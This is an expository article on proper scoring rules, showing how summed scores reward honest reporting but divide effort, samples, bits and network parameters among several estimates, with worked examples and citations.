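# How a summed score divides effort and accuracy among several estimates

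## Why a score that rewards honesty need not reward care

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what later happens. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to 1950, when Glenn Brier looked for a way to score weather forecasts that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. Economists have since used such rules to elicit people's beliefs, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. Often one forecaster gives several probabilities at once and receives a summed score, which is the total of a component score for each probability. Under such a score, the forecaster can do best by reporting every probability honestly and still gain little from working on some of them.

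In peer grading, a student might review a classmate's homework by stating three probabilities: 0.9 that the teaching staff will mark the answer correct, 0.7 that they will accept the proof as complete, and 0.8 that they will find the writing clear. The staff then mark the homework themselves, and the course scores each probability against the staff's mark and gives the student the sum. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the natural approach to a rubric with several elements.

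### Honest reporting

Suppose a student believes an event has probability p and reports probability q. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, so the reward is its negative. If the staff accept the answer and the proof but find the writing unclear, the three penalties are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, and the student's total is −0.74. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not.

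A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) starts with the simplest candidate, a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and shows that it is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. The table gives the expected scores of four possible reports by a student whose belief about the proof is 0.7.

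| Report | Pay the stated probability | Negative Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Under the first rule, the student does best by claiming certainty. Under the other two, the student does best by reporting the honest 0.7, and the same holds for any belief p. The expected Brier penalty for a report q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. For the log score, the expected reward p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive below q = p and negative above it.

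### The expected-score function

The best expected score that a given belief can earn is the expected-score function, written G(p). Under a proper rule it is simply what an honest forecaster expects. For the negative Brier score G(p) = −p(1 − p), and for the log score G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the negative of Shannon's entropy. Both are lowest at p = 1/2 and rise to zero at either end, so a forecaster who is surer, with good reason, expects to score more. (Conventions differ. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, so their "entropy" is −G, and Neyman's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors on "yes" and on "no", which doubles every figure here.)

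G is convex for every proper rule. For a fixed report q, the expected score is p times the score if the event happens plus (1 − p) times the score if it does not, which is a straight line in the belief p. Each possible report has its own line, and G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upward but never downward.

The construction also works in reverse, from a curve to a score. For any strictly convex curve, the tangent at the reported probability gives both possible scores. Its height at p = 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the score if it does not. For the curve −p(1 − p), the tangent at 0.7 has slope 0.4 and heights of −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.49 at p = 0, which are the negative Brier scores for a report of 0.7. A misreport lowers the expected score by the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent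 at the true belief. For the Brier score, this gap is (q − p)², where q is the true belief and p is the report.

Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore amounts to choosing a convex curve. John McCarthy stated this in 1956 without proof. Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability. Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971) generalised McCarthy's result to forecasts expressed as probability densities.

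### Adding the scores together

Let the total be w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃, where each S is a proper component score and each w, the component weight, is a positive number that the course announces in advance. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the outcomes are related, as a wrong answer and an incomplete proof usually are. Each report appears in only one term, so the student can maximise the expected total one term at a time. Multiplying a term by a positive weight does not change which report maximises its expectation. The summed score is therefore proper, and strictly proper if every component is.

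That argument does not depend on how large the weights are. With all three equal to 1, the honest student expects −0.09 − 0.21 − 0.16 = −0.46. If the course multiplies the proof component by five, the expected total drops to −1.30, but the best reports are still 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows more generally that multiplying a score by a positive constant leaves the best choices unchanged and multiplies both the entropy and the expected loss from a misreport by that constant. If a component has a weight of zero, every report on it is equally good.

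The result assumes, among other things, that the reports do not affect the outcomes. If the staff read the student's probabilities before marking and defer to them, the student gains by reporting whatever the staff will then make true. Neyman makes the same assumption when he observes that a bonus depending only on the outcome leaves a rule proper, because the expert cannot control the outcome.

Each extra point must also be worth the same to the student, whatever the total. Suppose only the proof counts and the course replaces the score with a prize for any Brier penalty below 0.05. The honest report of 0.7 can never win, because its penalty is 0.09 if the staff accept the proof and 0.49 if they don't. A report of 0.8 wins if they accept it, which the student thinks is 70% likely. Risk aversion also distorts reports, although a course that knew the student's attitude to risk could correct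 for this by transforming the reward.

Finally, each component's score must not depend on the reports for other components. A forecaster who gives an answer and then a probability that it is right breaks this condition, because the answer determines which event the probability is about. Training methods that rescale each component by its spread across a batch of responses also break it, as a later section discusses.

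### What honesty leaves out

So far we have taken the student's beliefs as given. Now suppose the course's records show that the staff mark 90% of answers correct, accept 70% of proofs and find 80% of homework clear. A second student, who knows these rates and never opens the homework, reports 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. These reports are also honest and exactly match the first student's, so no proper rule can penalize them.

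A standard decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel review shows where the second student falls short. The expected penalty equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration measures disagreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and discrimination measures how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. Someone who reports 0.7 for every proof has no miscalibration, because 70% of proofs do pass, but also no discrimination, so the expected penalty is just the uncertainty, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A student who reads each proof and correctly assigns 0.9 to half of them and 0.5 to the other half is just as well calibrated but has discrimination of 0.04, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.17.

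The difference between honesty and care dates from the start of the theory. In a letter about his 1956 paper, McCarthy (1981) described an employer who pays a weatherman for probabilities. The first problem is to get the weatherman to state what he believes. The second is to get him to run experiments at his own expense, and to pick the ones the employer would pick if the employer were deciding and bearing the costs. McCarthy's solution was to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any experiment. The weatherman then collects whatever a better forecast is worth to the business, and the side bet, being fair at those odds, adds nothing on average to that gain. An arbitrary proper score does not guarantee that he will run the experiments the employer would choose.

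What a proper score does pay for learning has an exact expression. Before any work the forecaster holds a prior belief and expects G(prior). Work leads to one of several possible posterior beliefs, and the forecaster then expects G at whichever one results. The reward for learning is the average gain:

E[G(posterior)] − G(prior).

Li and colleagues treat this difference as what a designer should maximise. For the student reading proofs under the Brier score, it is the average of −0.09 and −0.25, minus −0.21, or 0.04, which equals the discrimination. Under the log score, it is 0.102 for the same hour of reading.

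Convexity guarantees that the difference is never negative, even when the news lowers the expected score. If a student's reading ends at 0.5, the expected score drops from −0.21 to −0.25. But a student who now believes 0.5 and still reports 0.7 would expect −0.29, so the news is worth 0.04 once it changes the report. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, require that a measure of information never assign a negative amount to any piece of news. The decision-theoretic counterpart is I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this theorem in Hosiasson's work of 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

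The word "free" matters there, because if the effort of reading a proof is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, it outweighs a gain of 0.04, and the rational student reports the base rate without reading. Doubling the component weight doubles the gain to 0.08, and the student reads. The weight therefore determines which belief the student forms, even though it does not change the best report for a fixed belief.

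Neyman studies the same effect with a coin of unknown bias. The expert must state the probability that tomorrow's flip lands heads, initially considers every bias equally likely, and may flip the coin today at a fixed cost per flip. An expert who says 1/2 without flipping is as honest as one who flips until the bias is known. Under the negative Brier score, the first flip moves the belief from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3 and raises the expected score by 1/36, about 0.028. The second raises it by only 1/72, so at a cost of 0.025 per flip the expert stops after one. If the principal doubles the score, the second flip adds 0.028 and the expert flips twice, but not a third time. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, an essay on prediction markets, shows that under a log score with multiplier b, learning a fact is worth b times the information it carries about the question, so b acts as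 a price per unit of information. It concludes that b should reflect how much the question matters.

The shape of the score matters as well as its size. Suppose the student has time for one of two checks. The first is on whether the staff will call the method elegant, and will move the student's belief from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6. The second is on whether the staff will flag copied text, as they do in 5% of homework, and will move the probability from 0.05 to either 0 or 0.10. Each check's two possible results are equally likely. The first check improves the expected Brier score by 0.01 and the second by 0.0025, so a student graded by that score checks elegance. The corresponding improvements in the expected log score are 0.020 and 0.036, so a student graded by that score checks for copying. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, explain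 why choosing a score always involves a choice of this kind. Any proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted mixture of simple decisions, each of which trades false alarms against misses at its own rate. The Brier score weights all the trade-off rates equally, whereas the log score gives much more weight to the extreme rates, which matter for rare events. The next section explains how weight, shape and the effort each check requires together determine the division of a fixed total effort.

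### Effort, capacity and computation

The argument applies most directly to a person's effort. The student knows the weights, has to make the effort of reading, and chooses how much to read before reporting anything. The score doesn't include that effort. The student subtracts it privately, so a designer often has to guess how large it is. The formula may still understate how much people do. McCarthy allows in a letter that people often want to do what others expect of them, apart from the direct reward.

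A model's capacity is also limited, but nobody chooses what to study during training. A procedure adjusts a limited set of parameters to lower the average total loss over a body of data. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, minimising any strictly proper score will find it, given enough data. If no setting does, the choice of score matters, because different proper scores rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. The weights and shapes of the components then help determine which errors remain in the fitted model. However, no step of training compares the effort of study with E[G(posterior)] − G(prior), so that expression is at best a guide to what a trained model will do, and only experiments can show how good a guide it is.

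Computation while answering is more like the coin flips. Neyman gives the example of ensemble weather forecasts, which run between five and a hundred simulations from slightly different starting conditions and report, roughly, the fraction in which it rains. Each further simulation takes time and energy and improves the estimate a little, as one more flip would. A language model that reasons at length before giving several probabilities also uses computation on each of them, but it receives no score while it is answering. The component weights can affect how it uses that computation only through what earlier training reinforced, or through instructions that state the weights.

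## How weight, curvature and cost divide a scarce resource

The student who had time for only one check compared the gain in expected score from checking elegance with the gain from checking for copied text. Most forecasters can instead move a few hours, simulations or parameters from one estimate to another. The best division then depends on how much the next small piece of information adds to each component score.

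### What a small gain in information is worth

Suppose evidence moves a belief from p to q. A forecaster who still reported p would lose the vertical gap at q between the expected-score curve G and its tangent at p. This gap is called a Bregman divergence. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that the average gap equals the value of the evidence, E[G(posterior)] − G(prior). The slope of the tangent drops out because the possible posteriors average to the prior.

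A Taylor expansion turns this into a rule of thumb. For a small move, the gap is about ½G″(p)(q − p)², where G″ is the curvature, the second derivative of the expected-score function. The average of (q − p)² is the variance of the posterior belief. With a component weight wᵢ, evidence about estimate i is therefore worth about

wᵢ · ½Gᵢ″(pᵢ) · Var(posterior).

For the Brier score, G(p) = p² − p, so the curvature is 2 everywhere. Because G has no terms above second order, the expansion is exact, and the gain equals the weight times the variance. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes the average gap as a generalisation of the variance, equal to it when the convex function is x².

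For the log score the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), so half of it is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10.5 at p = 0.05. A check that moves a belief from 0.05 to either 0.04 or 0.06 has a variance of 0.0001. The formula values it at 0.00105 under the log score, and the exact figure is 0.00106. The approximation is worse for big moves. The copying check, which moves the belief from 0.05 to either 0 or 0.10, comes out at 0.026 instead of the true 0.036. (A later section takes up the search for the curve that best rewards effort on a single estimate.)

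### Equal returns

Let Vᵢ(e) be the expected gain on component i, before weighting, from e units of effort, and let cᵢ be the cost of each unit. A forecaster with a fixed budget wants the largest possible sum of wᵢVᵢ(eᵢ). At the best division, there is a single number λ such that

wᵢVᵢ′(eᵢ)/cᵢ = λ for every estimate that gets some effort, and wᵢVᵢ′(0)/cᵢ ≤ λ for every estimate that gets none.

If one estimate gave a higher return per unit of cost than another, the forecaster could raise the total score by shifting a little effort from the other estimate to that one. The number λ is the amount by which one more unit of budget would raise the total score.

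Suppose the coin of unknown bias from the previous section comes in two versions, a gold one whose Brier component has weight 4 and a silver one with weight 1. For an unweighted component, the nth flip adds 1/(6(n + 1)(n + 2)), which gives 1/36, 1/72, 1/120 and so on. The gold coin's flips are therefore worth 0.111, 0.056, 0.033, 0.022 and 0.016, and the silver coin's are worth 0.028 and 0.014. An expert who has three flips and must decide in advance how many to give each coin does best to flip only the gold one. The fourth flip goes to the silver coin and the next two to the gold, so with six flips the gold coin gets five and the silver coin gets one.

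Choosing the most valuable flip each time gives the best overall plan here because each further flip of the same coin is worth less than the last. *TS-Neyman* (2026) similarly proves that, when sampling from a population divided into separate groups, giving each new sample to the group where it helps most is optimal at every budget. This step-by-step method can fail when each additional unit of effort is worth more than the last.

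### Paying for output and scoring beliefs

Economists use the same condition for paid work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent who divides effort among several tasks and receives a fixed sum plus a commission on a noisy measure of each task. If each measure rises one for one with effort, the agent works on a task until its commission equals the marginal cost of more effort. When an hour of either of two tasks has the same marginal cost, the agent works on both only if their commissions are equal. Otherwise, the agent drops the task that pays less.

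Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known example is teaching. Tests can measure basic skills, but curiosity and creative thinking are much harder to measure, so a bonus for test results draws effort away from them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is the best linear contract for a building contractor whose job has an essential but unmeasurable part, even if the contractor does not mind risk. Their proof assumes that people do some work willingly and will divide it as the client asks, but stop dividing it that way if they earn any commission on the measurable part.

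In a summed score, the component weight takes the place of the commission. But a forecaster usually has diminishing returns on each belief, so a lower weight reduces the effort on an estimate without necessarily ending it. (The 1991 model can also allow for diminishing returns if one redefines effort, but the cost then no longer depends on a simple total of hours.) The forecaster's prior belief also matters more, because effort earns only the improvement over what that belief would already score. The designer can change the score's curvature as well as its weight, as long as the curve stays convex.

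The warning about unmeasured work applies here almost unchanged. If a course scores three probabilities but not the written comments on them, a student short of time has a reason to neglect the comments. The course could restore some effort on the comments by lowering the weights on the probabilities, since a task becomes relatively more attractive when the alternatives earn fewer points.

Risk also limits how strongly a designer can reward effort. In the 1991 model, when tasks are independent and the agent is risk-averse, the best commission falls as the measure becomes noisier, because the agent demands compensation for variable pay. A scored forecaster faces variable pay even when they know the exact probability. Someone who correctly reports 0.7 scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, and doubling the weight doubles that gap.

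### Samples

How much extra effort an estimate receives for an extra unit of weight depends on how quickly effort reduces error, so this amount differs among samples, bits and parameters.

Suppose an analyst must estimate the average waiting time at a city clinic and at a village clinic, and can read 40 patient records in all. The analyst's score is minus a weighted sum of squared errors, with weight 9 on the city and 1 on the village. (Squared error rewards an honest report of the mean, and the Brier score is the special case of a quantity that is either 0 or 1.) If individual waits have standard deviation σ, the average of n records has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The weighted total is then Σwᵢσᵢ²/nᵢ, and the return on one more record is about wᵢσᵢ²/nᵢ². Setting these returns equal gives

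nᵢ ∝ σᵢ√wᵢ.

With equal noise, the analyst should read 30 city records and 10 village records. If σ = 1, the weighted error is 9/30 + 1/10 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for an equal split. Splitting the records in proportion to the weights, with 36 from the city and 4 from the village, also gives 0.5 because it leaves too few village records.

The unweighted version of this rule is Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, derive it by minimising Σσᵢ²/nᵢ, which gives samples in proportion to σᵢ. Replacing σᵢ with σᵢ√wᵢ gives the weighted rule, so a weight of nine has the same effect as tripling σᵢ. The same square root appears in *TS-Neyman*, where the aim is to estimate the average of a whole population. The error in each group's mean is weighted by the square of the group's size, so the number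 of samples is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), which is about choosing which data points to label, gives an idealised rule in which each point's probability of being sampled is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance.

If records use different amounts of the budget, the rule becomes nᵢ ∝ σᵢ√(wᵢ/cᵢ), where cᵢ is the amount each record uses. Suppose a city record takes nine minutes to read, a village record takes one, and the analyst has 40 minutes. The city's longer reading time cancels its higher weight, so the analyst reads four of each. The city records take 36 of the 40 minutes, which shows that an estimate can get few samples and still use most of the budget if each sample takes long to read.

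Curvature affects the division when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of frost in one valley and of a flood in another by running separate simulations for each and reporting the fraction in which the event occurs. The variance of that fraction is p(1 − p)/n, so the expected loss from sampling error is about w · ½G″(p) · p(1 − p)/n. Under the Brier score this is wp(1 − p)/n, so events with probabilities near 50% should get more simulations if the weights are equal. If frost has a probability of 0.5 and a flood has a probability of 0.05, then 400 simulations divide into about 279 for frost and 121 for the flood. Under the log score the p(1 − p) in the variance cancels the one in the curvature, leaving w/(2n). With equal weights, the forecaster should then run 200 simulations of each, whatever the two probabilities are. This result holds only if the samples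 are large and the forecaster never reports exactly 0 or 1, because the penalty is infinite when such a report turns out to be wrong.

All these rules require the noise levels, which a forecaster seldom knows at the start. Lin and colleagues study a procedure that samples everything equally in a pilot stage, estimates each σ and then uses those estimates to allocate the remaining samples. When the noise levels differ, this procedure beats equal sampling at modest sample sizes. Errors in the estimated σ reduce the gain, so a short pilot can lead to worse results than equal sampling.

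### Bits

A sensor that transmits temperature and pressure over a slow line has to divide bits instead of samples. Suppose the two readings are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1, and the errors have weights of 4 for temperature and 1 for pressure. In information theory, b bits can at best reduce the squared error of a Gaussian quantity from σ² to σ²/4ᵇ. (Reaching that limit requires encoding many readings together.) Each extra bit removes three quarters of whatever error remains, so its return is proportional to the remaining weighted error, wᵢDᵢ. At the best division this product is the same for every quantity that gets any bits:

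Dᵢ = min(σᵢ², θ/wᵢ),

where the budget determines θ. Engineers call this reverse water-filling, and θ is the water level. *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (2022) gives the unweighted form, min(σᵢ², θ), and credits Claude Shannon's work of 1949 and the textbook by Cover and Thomas. Multiplying each quantity by √wᵢ beforehand turns the unweighted problem into the weighted one.

With 2 bits in total, θ = 1/2, so the errors are 1/8 for temperature and 1/2 for pressure. Temperature gets 1.5 bits and pressure gets 0.5. The weighted error is 4/8 + 1/2 = 1. It would be 1.25 if each reading got one bit, or if temperature got both.

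Raising the ratio of the weights raises the water level. At 16:1 the water level reaches 1, the variance of pressure. Above that ratio, pressure gets no bits, and the receiver uses the average pressure as its estimate. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which only the components with the largest variance get any bits when the allowed error is high enough.

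When both readings get bits, temperature gets ½log₂(w₁/w₂) more than pressure, which is one bit when the weights are 4:1. This difference stays the same as the budget grows, so the weights hardly affect the shares of a large budget. With 20 bits, for example, temperature gets 10.5 and pressure gets 9.5. In sampling, a 4:1 weight ratio gives the more heavily weighted estimate twice as many samples at any budget.

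Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, apply the weighted rule to compressing large language models. Storing a model's parameters with fewer bits introduces errors, and an error matters more if the parameter multiplies an input that varies widely. GPTQ, a common compression method, gives every parameter the same number of bits. In the simplest version of the problem, varying the number saves ½log₂(A/M) bits per parameter, where A is the arithmetic mean of the weights and M is their geometric mean. For weights of 4 and 1, the saving is 0.16 bits. Using data from one model, Llama-3-8B, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy estimate that GPTQ comes within about 0.1 bit of a method that varies the number, if it first applies a random rotation to the parameters. An equal division can therefore be nearly optimal if the encoding mixes important and unimportant directions.

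### Parameters

No exact formula connects the size of a neural network to its error, but researchers often find that error falls as a power of size. Suppose the loss on component i is βᵢNᵢ^(−α), where Nᵢ is the number of parameters serving it, βᵢ measures its difficulty and α is the same for all components. The return on one more parameter is αwᵢβᵢNᵢ^(−α−1), and setting the returns equal gives

Nᵢ ∝ (wᵢβᵢ)^(1/(1+α)).

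Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* that the loss on a subtask in small networks was roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons. This corresponds to α = 1, which gives the same square-root rule as in sampling. They also consider how to minimise a/n₁ + b/n₂ for a fixed number of neurons, and note that the best ratio of n₁ to n₂ does not depend on the total. For large language models, they derive an exponent of 1/3 when N counts parameters. This is close to the 0.34 that an earlier study measured, but they say the agreement may be a coincidence.

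The exponent α considerably affects how the resource is divided. With equal difficulty and weights of 9:1, the component with weight 9 gets 75% of the resource if α = 1 and 84% if α = 1/3. Its share approaches 90%, in proportion to its weight, as α approaches zero, and 50% as α grows. When α is small, returns diminish slowly, and the favoured component gets a larger share but less advantage in accuracy. At α = 1/3 it has more than five times as many parameters as the other component and 42% lower loss. At α = 1 it has three times as many and 67% lower loss.

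| Resource, with weights of 9:1 | Share of the component with weight 9 | Share of the component with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, equal noise, any budget | 75% | 25% |
| Parameters, α = 1/3, any budget | 84% | 16% |
| Bits, 1 in total | 100% | 0% |
| Bits, 4 in total | 70% | 30% |
| Bits, 20 in total | 54% | 46% |

The power-law rule describes the best division, which training may not find. The rule also assumes that each parameter serves one component, whereas real networks share many parameters among tasks. It is therefore more useful for choosing what pattern to look for in an experiment than for predicting how a particular network divides its parameters.

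### When a forecaster abandons an estimate

Under the sampling and power-law rules, every estimate with a positive weight gets some of the resource, because the return on the first unit is unlimited. The first bit about pressure has only a limited return, and if that return is below λ, the sensor sends no bits about pressure.

When the analyst has prior knowledge, the best sampling plan can also leave one estimate with no new records. Suppose last year's figures are as informative about the village clinic as 14 new records would be. The return on the first new village record is then about 1/14², or 0.0051. Even after 40 city records, the return on another is 9/40², or 0.0056. So the analyst should spend the whole budget on the city and report last year's average for the village. Without earlier figures, the village received ten records under the same weights and budget.

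This is a standard result in the economics of attention. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) review models of people who can learn anything but must spend effort to process information. Such people attend more to important and volatile quantities. If processing information takes enough effort, or their prior is strong enough, they may take the same action every time, like the student who reports the base rate without opening the homework.

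A fixed overhead can also make it better to ignore an estimate entirely. Suppose the sensor must use half a bit on a label before it can send anything about pressure. The best division of the remaining 1.5 bits gives a weighted error of 1.41, while ignoring pressure gives a lower error of 1.25. The forecaster has to compare whole plans, because the return on the next bit doesn't account for the overhead. Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar jump when an employer sets a commission. If even the first moment of work is unpleasant, a commission too small to make up for that produces no effort, and one large enough to produce effort exposes the worker to at least a certain amount of risk.

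Increasing returns lead to all-or-nothing divisions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analyse a small network with fewer internal dimensions than features to represent. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it occupies, which can't exceed one. Their equal-return condition therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. A feature gets a whole dimension if its return is still above λ at a capacity of one, and nothing if its return is already below λ at zero capacity.

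In that model, the division depends on the kurtosis of the inputs, a measure of how often they take extreme values. Features that are usually absent and occasionally strong typically have high kurtosis. At a kurtosis of 5, features share dimensions if their importance lies between λ/2 and λ. More important features get a dimension each, and less important ones get nothing. At a kurtosis of 3 (the value for a Gaussian) or below, features don't share dimensions and the most important ones get them all, so a small change in importance can move a feature from no capacity to a full dimension.

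### Evidence that serves several estimates

So far each unit of effort has improved one estimate. But a student who reads a proof closely may also learn whether the answer is right and whether the writing is clear. Because the component scores add up, shared evidence earns the total of its separate gains:

Σ wᵢ · ½Gᵢ″(pᵢ) · Varᵢ(posterior).

Suppose reading moves the probability for the proof from 0.7 to either 0.5 or 0.9, for the answer from 0.9 to either 0.8 or 1, and for the writing from 0.8 to either 0.7 or 0.9, each with equal chances. Under Brier scores with weights of 1, the expected gains are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. If reading takes effort equivalent to 0.05 points, the total gain of 0.06 justifies it, though no single gain would. When evidence affects all three estimates equally and the curvatures are the same, the total gain is proportional to the sum of the weights.

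Adding a component to the score can therefore improve the other estimates instead of competing with them for effort. If the course had scored only the proof, the student would not have read it. Scoring the answer and the writing too improves the forecast about the proof. Sampling also changes when estimates share an unknown. Suppose three estimates have weights of 1 and equal noise, and there are 40 samples to divide. If each estimate depends on a different unknown, each gets about 13 samples. If two depend on the same unknown, that unknown has a combined weight of 2 and gets about 23 samples, all of which improve both estimates.

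*Choosing what to pay attention to* (Fulton, 2022) analyzes what to learn when many unknowns affect many decisions. The best information is often about combinations of the unknowns, and a decision-maker may want fewer signals than there are unknowns. In one application, a firm sets prices in two markets without knowing the demand in either or its own production cost. With perfect information, it would usually charge different prices. If information is costly, it may do best to learn only about overall conditions and charge the same price in both. So a forecaster can gain more by studying a broad question that affects several estimates than by studying any one of them.

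Pieces of evidence can also depend on one another, and *Informational Substitutes* gives an example in which the weights determine whether returns diminish. Suppose a forecaster must call two independent fair coin tosses, one red and one blue. Two witnesses both know the red result. Each also holds a random slip marked 0 or 1, and the blue coin landed heads exactly when the slips differ, so one slip alone reveals nothing about the blue coin. If a correct call earns points equal to that coin's weight, the first witness raises the expected score by half the red weight and the second raises it by half the blue weight, so returns diminish only when the red weight is larger.

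The second witness is worth less than the first if red has the larger weight, and more if blue does. When blue has the larger weight, the equal-return condition becomes unreliable. For example, with weights of 1 for red and 3 for blue and a cost of 0.75 points per interview, the first interview gains only 0.5 points, so a forecaster who judges one interview at a time never begins, even though both interviews together would gain 2 points for a cost of 1.5.

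### Multiplying every weight by the same number

Doubling all the weights doubles every return, but it changes the best allocation only if the budget is not fixed. Suppose the clinic analyst has weights of 9 and 1 and a budget of 40 records. Quadrupling both weights quadruples λ from 0.01 to 0.04, but the best division is still 30 and 10. Suppose instead that there is no limit, but the analyst counts the effort of reading each record as a loss of 0.01 points. With the original weights, the analyst reads until the return falls to 0.01, again at 30 and 10. Quadrupling the weights now raises the numbers to 60 and 20.

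Fulton uses the same equations for a fixed budget and for a constant price of information. With a fixed budget, λ takes the value that uses up the budget exactly. With a constant price, λ equals that price, and the total amount of information adjusts instead.

In the sampling example, the analyst reads more records but keeps the ratio at 3:1. With other resources, the ratio can change. If each bit the sensor sends carries a fixed penalty, and the best allocation under that penalty is 1.5 bits for temperature and 0.5 for pressure, quadrupling both weights adds one bit to each. Temperature's share then falls from 75% to 62.5%. A larger increase in the weights can also lead the forecaster to resume work on an abandoned estimate, because the benefit of the first unit spent on it now outweighs the penalty.

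Training a network can fall into either case. If the number of parameters is fixed and the loss is the only objective, multiplying the whole loss by ten does not change which parameter values minimise it. If training also penalises the use of parameters, multiplying the loss makes the penalty relatively smaller, so the best solution can use more of them. Song and colleagues saw this in small networks, as a later section describes. Multiplying the loss on both tasks by the same factor increased the number of neurons in use but left their division between the tasks almost the same.

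## Which scoring rules best reward effort on one estimate

Any strictly proper scoring rule makes informative work worthwhile if the designer scales it up far enough, so there is little reason to compare rules unless payments are limited. Under such a limit, the designer should maximise the reward for effort, which is the difference E[G(posterior)] − G(prior), rather than the score itself. Li and colleagues point out that a course designed only to produce high scores could give every student almost the maximum, whatever they reported.

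Researchers limit payments in different ways. Li and colleagues require every payment to lie between 0 and 1, whatever the forecaster reports and whatever happens. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, require only that an honest forecaster's expected payment lie in that range. Their limit allows the log score, whose penalty for a confident mistake is unbounded. Neyman fixes the average payment to a forecaster who knows the true probability.

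Two earlier economists reached different answers, according to the summary by Li and colleagues. Kent Osband (1989) considered a forecaster who can work a little more or a little less, and a principal who wants a small squared error. Under Osband's restrictions on the permitted rules, the best rule is quadratic, like the Brier score. Luis Zermeño (2011) considered a yes/no event and a principal who knows what effort costs the forecaster and wants to secure a given level of effort for the lowest expected payment. The best expected-score function is then V-shaped.

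### Buying evidence one flip at a time

The coin of unknown bias in the first section comes from *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, a 2021 paper by Eric Neyman, George Noarov and Matthew Weinberg that is also a chapter of Neyman's thesis. The expert pays c per flip and can stop at any time. The principal wants the final report to be close to the true bias p.

Suppose the expert has flipped n times and now gives heads a probability of q. After one more flip the belief will take one of two values, which are 1/(n + 3) apart, so its variance is q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². By the curvature formula in the previous section, when n is large the flip is worth about

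½G″(q) · q(1 − q)/n².

The expert stops when this falls to c. By then q is close to p, so the number of flips is about

n ≈ √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c)).

The fraction of heads in n flips has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Substituting for n gives a typical error of

(2c · p(1 − p)/G″(p))^(1/4).

Because of the fourth root, precision is expensive. Halving the error takes four times as many flips, and to get them the principal has to make the score sixteen times as large. (An expert who looks only one flip ahead might miss a series of flips that is worthwhile as a whole. Neyman proves that this hardly matters when flips are cheap, since an expert who plans ahead perfectly makes almost the same number.)

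To compare rules fairly, Neyman puts them on a common scale, where an expert who reports 1/2 without flipping scores 0 and one who knows the bias exactly scores 1 on average over all biases. The Brier score then has a curvature of 24 everywhere, while the log score has a curvature of about 5.18/(p(1 − p)). If each flip costs 0.00001, the formula gives about 509 flips under the log score for any bias. Under the Brier score, it gives 548 flips for a fair coin and 239 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. The typical error for the fair coin is about 2 percentage points under either score. For the 5% coin, it is 1.0 points under the log score and 1.4 under the Brier score.

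The principal doesn't know the bias in advance, so what matters is the average over all biases. Neyman measures the average of the absolute error raised to a power ℓ, and defines an incentivization index for each rule:

Ind^ℓ = ∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(ℓ/4) dx.

As c approaches zero, the average error becomes proportional to c^(ℓ/4) times this index, and the constant of proportionality is the same for every rule that meets some smoothness conditions. Of two such rules, the one with the lower index therefore produces the smaller average error once c is small enough. In simulations, the index also predicted how the rules ranked at more ordinary values of c.

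The table compares three common rules with the best possible one. Each entry is the best rule's typical error divided by the listed rule's, so 1 would mean the listed rule does as well as the best. A higher ℓ emphasizes large errors more. The spherical score is x/√(x² + (1 − x)²), where x is the probability given to what happened.

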